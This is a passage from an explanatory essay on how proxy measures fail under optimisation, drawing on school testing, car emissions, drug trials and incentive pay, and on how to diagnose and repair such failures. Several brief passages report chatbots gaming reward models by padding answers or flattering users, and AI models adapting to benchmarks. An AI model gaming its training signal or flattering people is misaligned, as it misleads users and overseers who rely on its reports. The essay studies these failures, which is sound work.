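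The theorem says nothing about the route to the maximum. Suppose the optimiser raises x without touching y until the budget runs out, and then gives up only as much y as necessary. From (3, 3), the route looks like this:

| x | y | True value | y lost per further unit of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 4 |
| 4.10 | 1.51 | 5.61 | 6 |
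| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 | 11 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | – |

The true value rises at first, as the gold scores did in the experiments with reward models. From (2, 2), x can reach 4 before y has to fall, which gives a true value of 6. After that, each further gain in x reduces y by more than the one before, and the last 0.05 of x lowers y by 0.70. Continuing to the maximum x therefore loses most of the gain in true value, though the result is still slightly better than the start.

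### Neth's conditions for harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wanted a general condition under which optimisation eventually does harm, and they proposed compactness. For every true value, the set of feature combinations that are within the budget and have at least that value must be closed and bounded, ignoring the features' lowest possible levels. Roughly, nobody can keep moving in one direction without exceeding the budget or falling below that value. If the condition holds, maximising a proxy can push the true value below any level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough.

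Neth objects that this proviso matters. The example above satisfies compactness, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up slightly better off, because y cannot fall below zero. If y could fall to −5, the true value would end at about −0.7. Compactness also rules out any goal with a limit on how bad things can get, although a proxy can do harm there too.

Neth replaces compactness with two other conditions:

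- **Minimal balance:** in every possible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its lowest level.
- **Actual balance:** at the start, some omitted feature is above its lowest level, and every possible state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the start.

Maximising the proxy cannot give the best result if minimal balance holds, and it gives a worse result than doing nothing if actual balance holds. In the example, minimal balance holds from any starting point because the best combination includes some beauty. Actual balance holds from (3, 3), where the true value is 6, but not from (2, 2), where it is 4. The true value can reach 4.25 with y at zero, so a loss is certain only when the starting value is above 4.25.

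Actual balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the theorem has already shown that the omitted feature will reach its lowest level. But managers can usefully ask whether they would accept the worst possible level of something their proxy omits in return for the highest possible score. A hospital that would not give up all concern for safety to get the shortest possible waiting times should not try to minimize them.

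Neth also compares the loss from using a proxy with the resources needed to find out the true value. In the example, maximising x yields 4.25 instead of 6.64, a loss of about 2.39. Measuring and maximising the true value would therefore be worthwhile if doing so took resources worth less than 2.39 in the same units.

### Why weaker incentives can be better

An employer can also reduce the pressure by tying less of a worker's pay to the proxy. The American manufacturer Lincoln Electric once paid its typists for each keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. Many companies pay fixed wages instead, even when they could measure part of the work. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this with a model of a worker who has several tasks. A larger reward for the measured task can draw effort away from the others, so the best bonus may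 be small or zero.

Suppose a teacher spends a hours a week preparing pupils for a test and b hours teaching them to write, which the test does not cover. The teacher gets satisfaction worth 6 from each hour of either task, plus a bonus worth s for each hour of test preparation. Work becomes more tiring as the hours increase, and time spent on one task makes the other more tiring too. The teacher chooses a and b to maximise

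(6 + s)a + 6b − (a² + ab + b²)/2.

For a bonus s of up to 6, the solution is a = 4 + 4s/3 and b = 4 − 2s/3. Suppose also that test knowledge and writing are of little use without each other, so the value of the pupils' education is a × b.

| Bonus (s) | Hours on the test (a) | Hours on writing (b) | Value of education (a × b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
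| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps, because it makes the teacher work more in total. Doubling it to 3 removes the benefit, and at 6 the pupils learn no writing at all. The hours of test preparation triple, so the test results probably look better and better. If the school also counts the cost of the bonus, the best bonus is smaller still.

The result depends on how the two tasks combine. If the value of education were a + b, it would rise from 8 without a bonus to 12 with the largest one, so a strong incentive would be best. The result also depends on the teacher caring about the work. A teacher who got no satisfaction from either task would do nothing without a bonus and only test preparation with one. Weak incentives therefore work best when people already share some of the goal, which supports part of Burns's reply.

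John and colleagues report that later economic models repeatedly lead to a similar conclusion, that the best incentive is weaker when people can distort the measure more easily.

### Monitoring how hard people push

Neth suggests optimising a proxy only until the true value starts to fall, then looking for a better one. This requires only evidence of whether the true value is rising or falling, not an exact measure of it, and an audit measure can often provide that evidence. But the evidence may arrive late, and the true value may fall for unrelated reasons.

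The speed of optimisation matters more when audit results take longer to arrive. Suppose that in the example, starting from (3, 3), x rises by 0.2 a month and each monthly audit takes three months to report. The audit for month 4 is the first to show a fall in the true value, but its result arrives in month 7. By then x has reached its maximum and the true value is 4.25, below its starting value of 6. If x rises by only 0.1 a month, with the same proxy and audit, the audit for month 7 is the first to show a fall. Its result arrives in month 10, when the true value is back at 6.

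Low pressure does not make a poor measure valid. In another commentary, Kapeller and colleagues note that scientific publishers have profit margins of 20 to 40%, partly because researchers write and review papers for them without payment. The publishers' profits would be a poor measure of how well they serve science even if nobody were trying to increase them.

Organisations should still record how much pressure they put on a measure, alongside the score. An employer can track the share of pay that depends on the measure, and an AI developer can track how far training has moved a chatbot from its starting point. A ranking site can count how many variants each company tests before publishing a score. If one of these numbers rises sharply, the next audit should come sooner, even if the score still looks good.

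## Finding the cause of a failure and choosing the repair

An audit can show that a proxy has failed without showing why, and a repair that works for one kind of failure may do nothing for another. Collecting more votes makes a chatbot's rating more precise, but the rating still rewards flattery. Refitting a model every week helps when search habits change, but it would not stop a carmaker from specially preparing the cars it submits for testing.

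In nearly all of the seven cases, people confirmed the failure by looking at something other than the proxy. They counted deaths, read drivers' fuel logs, compared flu estimates with doctors' reports or reviewed coding tasks one by one. Each check suits a particular kind of failure, so together they could help diagnose new failures.

### Telling the causes apart

Regressional failure is the easiest to check for, by measuring the top scorers again under the same conditions and seeing how far their scores fall. In the earlier example of a test with a mean of 100, where half the variation is noise, people who scored 130 should average about 115 the second time. If they average 108, 15 of the 22 lost points are due to luck and the other 7 to something else. But repeating the same test doesn't remove any advantage gained from coaching or tuning, so a score that stays high on a retest may still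 be a poor measure of the goal.

Extremal failure shows up in a plot of the goal against the proxy as optimisation pressure increases. With ordinary noise, the goal rises more slowly than the proxy but keeps rising. In extremal failure it levels off or falls, as the gold scores did when training pushed chatbots too far. Causal failure can produce the same curve if people turn to tricks once they have run out of honest improvements. An investigator can tell the two apart by looking at cases that reached the same high proxy value without any optimisation pressure. If a chatbot's 800-word answers were useful before training but are mostly padding afterwards, length itself is harmless and training has taught the chatbot to add words without adding content, which is causal failure. If 800-word answers were already too long before training, the failure is extremal.

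The best test for causal failure is a randomised experiment, which changes the proxy in a random half of cases and measures the goal in both halves. The trial of heart drugs did this and showed that removing extra heartbeats with those drugs did not save lives. An experiment like this tests one way of changing the proxy, so another drug could still succeed. It also cannot show whether the treatment had no benefit or had a benefit outweighed by harm, which is still unclear for the cholesterol drug torcetrapib. Trying several doses helps separate causal from extremal failure, because harm that appears only at the highest dose suggests that the proxy has gone beyond its useful range.

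Adversarial failure shows up as a gap between the proxy and an audit measure, or as bunching just above a threshold. Suppose a state penalises schools where fewer than 60% of pupils pass. About 40 schools have each pass rate from 55% to 65%, except that only 10 have 59% and 70 have 60%. Someone has probably moved about 30 schools from 59% to 60%. But bunching can also occur without cheating, because a school that expects to fall just short has a good reason to work harder. Drift can also cause an audit gap, as air conditioning did in the car tests. If people are gaming the measure, the gap should grow when the stakes rise and be widest among those with most to gain. The gap in European car emissions grew faster once there were binding limits.

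To check for drift, an investigator can look at places where nothing depends on the measure. If the relation between proxy and goal has weakened there as well, gaming cannot be the whole explanation. Britain's narrow money supply, which had no target, served as a rough comparison for broad money. It is hard to tell a change in the world from a change in the measuring system. When Google began suggesting related searches, the effect on its flu estimates could have looked just like a change in the searches made by worried people. A dated record of changes to the system would help separate the two.

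### Luck in small schools

Two causes of failure can operate at once, as they did in American school testing. By 2002 nearly every state used test scores to hold public schools accountable, and California paid some teachers bonuses of up to $25,000. The goal was better teaching and learning, and the proxy was a school's average score or the improvement in that score.

Kane and Staiger (2002) used maths and reading scores for nearly 300,000 North Carolina pupils in grades three to five, roughly ages 8 to 11, to find out how much of a school's result was luck. They checked whether changes in a school's score lasted into the next year. Suppose a school's quality never changes, and its score each year is that quality plus a random error e. The first change in its score is e₂ − e₁ and the next is e₃ − e₂. Both contain e₂ but with opposite signs, so the correlation between successive changes is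 −0.5. If every change were permanent and unrelated to the last, the correlation would be zero.

*The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* (Kane and Staiger, 2002) reports a correlation of −0.37 between the change in a school's fourth-grade maths score one year and the change the next. The correlation would be −0.5 if all the variation in yearly changes were temporary, so dividing −0.37 by −0.5 gives the temporary share, 74%. Some states instead measured how much the same pupils had gained since the previous grade, and 90% of the variation in yearly changes in that measure was temporary. The median American elementary school had only 69 pupils in a grade, so a few unusually able or disruptive children could change its average substantially.

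Each year, North Carolina honoured the 25 schools whose pupils had gained most. Between 1997 and 2000, 27.7% of the smallest tenth of elementary schools won at least once, compared with 1.2% of the largest tenth. The small schools were no better on average, and they were also over-represented at the bottom, where the state sent in assistance teams. All but one of the elementary schools that received a team were in the smallest 40%. When small units are over-represented at both ends of a ranking, luck is the likely reason.

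An early version of the No Child Left Behind Act, the 2001 federal law on school testing, would have penalised schools that did not improve every year. North Carolina was one of the most successful states in the country, and the share of its pupils who were proficient in maths rose from 55% to 70% between 1994 and 1999. Yet fewer than 2% of its schools improved in both maths and reading five years running. Almost all of them would have failed at some point, and Congress rewrote the rule.

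Two repairs work well against luck. The simplest is to average several years of scores, which also reduces the effect of one-off events, such as a dog barking outside on the day of the test. The other is shrinkage, which moves each score towards the overall average by the earlier formula for noisy test scores. The share r of the difference that remains is smaller for schools with fewer pupils:

r = V / (V + s²/n).

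A school's estimated distance from the average is its observed distance multiplied by r = V/(V + s²/n), where V is the variance of true quality between schools, s² is the variance between pupils within a school and n is the number of pupils tested. Suppose V is 0.0225 and s² is 1. A school with 20 pupils scores 0.40 above average, and one with 200 pupils scores 0.20 above. For the small school, r is 0.31, so its estimate is 0.12 above average. For the large one, r is 0.82 and the estimate is 0.16, so the large school ranks higher after the adjustment.

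Kane and Staiger's version also gives recent years more weight. It explained more than twice as much of the variation in schools' later results as a single year's score did, and a simple average of past years usually achieved over half of that improvement. *Improving School Accountability Measures* (Kane and Staiger, 2001) likewise reports that the adjusted estimates predicted much better than one year's mean.

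### Inflated gains in Kentucky and Texas

Averaging cannot remove an error that recurs every year. In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a test with rewards and sanctions for schools. Its legislature required the test to follow the content of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils with no direct consequences for schools, which made NAEP an unusually good audit measure. After two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP. A 1998 study by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron found that after three years, maths gains were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. Koretz (2015) summarises both results in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*.

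Texas had a similar gap. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth-graders' reading scores in 1994 and 1998. Scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the pupils' race or ethnicity, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. The gap between white and black pupils also shrank substantially on the state test, while it widened slightly on NAEP. Some of the progress was real, since fourth-grade maths scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend.

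A smaller study by the same researchers suggests why more data would not have helped. They gave three other tests to about 2,000 pupils in 20 Texas schools a few weeks after the state test. Among individual pupils, state scores correlated with scores on the other tests at 0.42 to 0.53. Averaging scores by school normally strengthens such correlations because individual luck cancels out. It did so among the three other tests, whose school averages correlated with each other at 0.71 to 0.88. But school averages on the state test barely correlated with those on the other tests (−0.07 to 0.21). Luck among pupils is a poor explanation for this, since averaging should have reduced its effect. Schools may instead have differed in how much they prepared pupils for the state test, though, as Klein and colleagues say, 20 schools in one part of Texas are too few to establish that.

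Koretz distinguishes two ways teaching can inflate scores. In reallocation, teachers spend more time on topics the test covers often and less on important topics it leaves out. In coaching, they teach features of the questions that have little to do with the subject. For example, over four years New York set five questions on comparing numbers in scientific notation, and in four of them pupils had to find the largest of four powers of ten. A pupil could usually answer by picking the biggest exponent, without knowing what an exponent was. Changing the topics each year counters reallocation, and changing the format and wording counters coaching.

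A survey of Kentucky teachers gives some evidence for this. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) found that teachers credited early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

A school's scores can be both lucky and inflated. Suppose its pupils gain 0.50 standard deviations on the state test, while the average gain for the state is 0.30 on that test and 0.10 on NAEP. If r is 0.4, shrinkage reduces the school's gain to 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.38. The state's gain is 0.20 smaller on NAEP, so the audit suggests subtracting another 0.20 for inflation, which leaves 0.18. This subtraction is right only on average, because NAEP gives no results for individual schools and some schools will have coached more than others.

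### How good is the audit measure?

NAEP, the audit measure in Kentucky, leaves out some pupils with disabilities or limited English, and the excluded share in the state rose from 3.9% in 1994 to 8.9% in 1998. Over the same period, Kentucky's average NAEP reading score rose by a statistically significant 5.9 points. Wise used pupils' scores on the state test to study how the exclusions might have affected this result. If weak readers are more likely to be excluded, some of the NAEP gain was also artificial.

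NAEP is also noisy, since it typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each grade and subject. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), the most complete recent comparison of state and NAEP scores, covers 628 two-year changes between 2009 and 2024, excluding the pandemic. State scores rose about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores in each two-year period. In Texas in the 1990s, the gap in reading grew two to three times as fast. But only about half of the variation in NAEP's own two-year trends was real rather than noise, and since 2015 the share has been 38%.

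Shrinkage therefore helps with audits as well as with school scores. For the period since 2015, reardon and colleagues estimate that a state's NAEP trend has a typical error of 0.046 standard deviations. Estimating the NAEP trend from the state test alone gives an error of 0.087, while a shrunken estimate that uses both tests gives 0.022. Most of this improvement comes from pulling noisy results towards the average, since by their figures, giving every state the average trend would already reduce the typical error to about 0.032.

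Inflation also does not explain the whole gap of 0.05. A state may teach its own curriculum better without coaching students for the test, and its test would then correctly show more progress than NAEP.

### Catching teachers who cheat

Some of the inflation in scores came from cheating, where staff gave pupils the answers or changed their answer sheets. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for such cheating in Chicago's elementary schools by identifying classrooms with both an unexpected jump in scores, usually followed by a fall the next year, and suspicious answer patterns, such as many pupils giving the same string of responses. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms each year, and that its frequency responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

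Luck can also produce a jump followed by a fall, so the method needed a better test. Jacob and Levitt had more than 100 Chicago classrooms retested in spring 2002 (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002). Some had large gains and suspicious answers, some had large gains without suspicious answers, which suggested good teaching, and others they chose at random. If the gains were luck, both groups with large gains should have fallen back. Instead, the classrooms with suspicious answers lost their gains, while the other two groups kept theirs. This is strong evidence that the method separated cheating from luck and from good teaching.

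*Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that lax test security causes score inflation, whatever the stakes. Security matters, but cheating on the scale found in Chicago could not explain what happened in Texas. If 5% of classrooms cheated, each would have to raise its scores by four standard deviations to lift the state average by 0.2 standard deviations. Poor security also includes letting teachers see questions in advance, which could affect many more classrooms. But Texas used new questions every year, and because the format was familiar, teachers could still do plenty of coaching.

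### Matching repairs to causes

The table gives one example from the cases for each cause and repair. A single example cannot show that a repair will always behave the same way.

| Cause | Sign | Repair that fits | Repair that does nothing | Repair that does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Winners fall back when measured again (new chatbots on Arena) | Averaging and shrinkage (school scores) | Tighter security (small schools won prizes without cheating) | Requiring improvement every year (more than 98% of North Carolina schools would have failed) |
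| Extremal | The goal falls while the proxy rises (reward models) | Stopping earlier, or collecting new labels on current answers (reward models) | Averaging models that share a bias (reward models trained by the same labellers) | Penalising one known fault (shorter chatbot answers became less accurate) |
| Causal | A randomised change improves the proxy but not the goal (heart drugs) | Measuring outcomes for each new kind of treatment (cholesterol drugs) | Demanding a bigger change in the proxy (the heart trial required 80% fewer extra beats) | Approving first and checking outcomes later (Andexxa, which was followed by more blood clots) |
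| Adversarial | The proxy improves much faster than an audit measure (car emissions, Texas tests) | Measurements that the people being scored cannot predict or control (fuel meters, surprise retests) | Averaging more of the same scores (Texas schools) | Stricter targets on the same measure (the emissions gap grew faster) |
| Drift | The relation changes although nobody gains from moving the proxy (flu searches) | Regular recalibration (ARGO, price index weights) | Keeping the formula secret (Google's search terms) | Relying on old data for longer (1982–84 spending weights, used until the end of 1997) |

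Some of the harmful repairs, such as stricter emissions limits and early drug approval, can still be worth their cost.

The first and last rows conflict because averaging over more years brings in older data. Choosing ARGO's window involves the same trade-off. In North Carolina, the correlation between the lasting parts of a school's scores in two different years fell by about 10% for each extra year between them, roughly the rate at which teachers left their schools. A five-year average would therefore partly measure teachers who had left.

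### Secrecy against accountability

Keeping test questions secret makes coaching harder, but it can also hide mistakes. In 1999, New York City wrongly sent about 9,000 pupils to summer school because the test publisher had made an error in putting different years' tests on a common scale. Outsiders can catch such errors sooner if they can inspect the questions and the scaling method. According to Koretz, teachers and parents also object when a test with serious consequences is unpredictable, which is one reason states keep their tests similar from year to year.

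*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) discusses secrecy alongside other defences against gaming, including randomisation and choosing the exact measure only after the work is done. Randomisation can avoid much of the conflict. Koretz cites a proposal by the economist Eric Hanushek to build a very large bank of questions covering the whole subject and give each pupil a random selection. The state could publish the bank in advance, since the easiest way to prepare for thousands of varied questions is to learn the subject. A spelling teacher who draws new words each week from a known list uses the same method.

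Such a bank is expensive to write, and it works only if the questions really vary. It is also less suitable for testing AI models, because they can memorise thousands of answers much more easily than a child can. A coding benchmark's current tasks are therefore better kept secret.

### Revision against comparability

Keeping test questions similar from year to year makes score trends more precise, because differences in difficulty account for less of any change in scores. It also makes coaching easier. Koretz argues that test designers have worked hard on precision and neglected coaching, and that their estimates of progress are therefore more precise but often badly misleading.

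Changing the test makes coaching less useful but breaks the trend in scores. About a third of the state trends that reardon and colleagues could have compared with NAEP since 2009 were unusable because the test or its pass marks had changed. Between 2013 and 2015, when many states adopted new tests, only 17% of the trends remained comparable. Revision also causes political problems. Education Week (1998) reported that outside reviewers of Kentucky's test recommended a delay that would have made teachers wait at least two years for promised bonuses, and some educators warned that this would damage the programme's credibility.

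Running the old and new tests side by side reduces the conflict, much as the US price index uses an overlap month when its basket changes. A state could give each version to a random half of its pupils in the year of the change. The overlap can also be used to audit the scores. In 1991 Koretz and others used a randomised comparison to study a school district that had changed its test four years earlier. They found that third-grade maths scores on the current test were inflated by half a school year, although the stakes were low by later standards.

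### More measures against more targets

Every measure added to protect a neglected part of the goal can also become a target. When Kentucky tested science in fourth grade and maths in fifth, teachers spent much more time on each subject in the grade where it was tested. Teaching in each grade became narrower, even though testing both subjects had broadened the assessment as a whole.

How an institution combines the measures also matters. To win an award in California, a school had to meet a target overall and for each sufficiently large group, such as Hispanic or low-income pupils. Suppose a school has an 80% chance of meeting each target, and luck affects each one separately. Its chance of winning falls from 80% with one target to 41% with four, although its teaching is no worse. Among California's smallest elementary schools, the most diverse were about half as likely to win as those with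 a single group, even though their scores improved slightly more. Kane and Staiger point out that the rule gave districts a reason to segregate their schools and left the average minority pupil in a school that received less award money.

Averaging the groups' results together would reduce the effect of luck, but it could hide a group that was doing badly. A fairer compromise is to shrink each group's score, average it over several years and investigate if it stays low. An automatic penalty should require stronger evidence than one bad year.

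Adding more measures also tends to bring diminishing returns. Harris and Liu (2021), in *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, found that each added measure changed school ratings less, because schools that did well on one measure usually did well on the others. They conclude that extra measures may not be worth the cost. This holds for rating schools today, but two measures that agree before anyone is rewarded for them may diverge afterwards. A second measure with no reward attached is useful for detecting this.

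### Inquiry instead of fixed measures

Some researchers want AI regulators to rely much less on fixed measures. Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that benchmarks and safety tests belong to the same competitive system as the models they assess. A school needs people to study a test and change their teaching, but an AI developer can use benchmark results directly in training, so the model adapts without anyone working out how to game the test. Gasser and his colleagues therefore want regulators to oversee AI through continuing learning and inquiry.

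They are right about the speed of adaptation, though their description fits private tests less well. A model cannot train on tasks that its developer has never seen, so an outside body can slow adaptation considerably by keeping its tasks private. Developers will still learn what kinds of task to expect.

Inquiry is most useful for finding faults that nobody has thought to measure, as OpenAI's expert testers did with the flattering version of ChatGPT. But expert judgement is easy to dismiss, as OpenAI did, because it rarely comes with a number or an agreed threshold and because investigators may disagree about the same model. A regulator could use fixed tests to compare models and decide where to look, then give investigators the power to delay a release based on other evidence. Without that power, a company under pressure to launch will usually favour good test results over the investigators'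 concerns.

### What upkeep requires

Choosing a good repair once is not enough, because the cause can change. An institution that relies on a proxy has seven continuing duties:

1. **Write down the goal.** Arena and its critics disagreed about whether its ranking should measure preference or usefulness. Koretz adds that a school curriculum does not fully define the goal either. An employer near Washington who hires from Virginia, Maryland and the city itself wants the same mathematical skills from everyone, whatever each curriculum contains.

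2. **Keep measuring a sample of the goal, or the closest thing to it.** The official count of doctor visits did this for Google's flu estimates. The sample can be small and slow, as long as nobody stops collecting it when the proxy seems to be working.

3. **Schedule audits that are large enough to find the likely error.** An extra gain of 0.05 standard deviations is only about as large as the typical error in one state's NAEP trend. To have an 80% chance of detecting it in a single state, NAEP would need to test between six and seven times as many pupils. Pooling results from many states is cheaper but cannot identify which ones have inflated scores.

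4. **Number the versions and record every change.** Outsiders lacked a full record of this kind for Google's search engine and flu model.

5. **Decide in advance what result will retire the measure.** The RealToxicityPrompts benchmark had no such rule to end its use once it had stopped separating models. A rule agreed beforehand shortens the argument, though the EU's proposed delay to its plug-in hybrid correction shows that an industry can still press for an exception at the last moment.

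6. **Set aside money for the work.** When money ran short, even the US price index had to rely more heavily on second-best estimates.

7. **Give the measure an owner who does not benefit from the scores.** Argentina's government published low inflation figures while it owed money on bonds linked to them. Less blatant conflicts matter too. Koretz notes that policymakers usually have no incentive to make studies of score inflation possible, because the inflated gains make their own policies look successful.

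If an institution cannot do all seven, it should give priority to measuring the goal directly on a sample of cases, since audits, recalibration and retirement all depend on that sample. If it cannot do even that, it should attach smaller rewards and penalties to the proxy.
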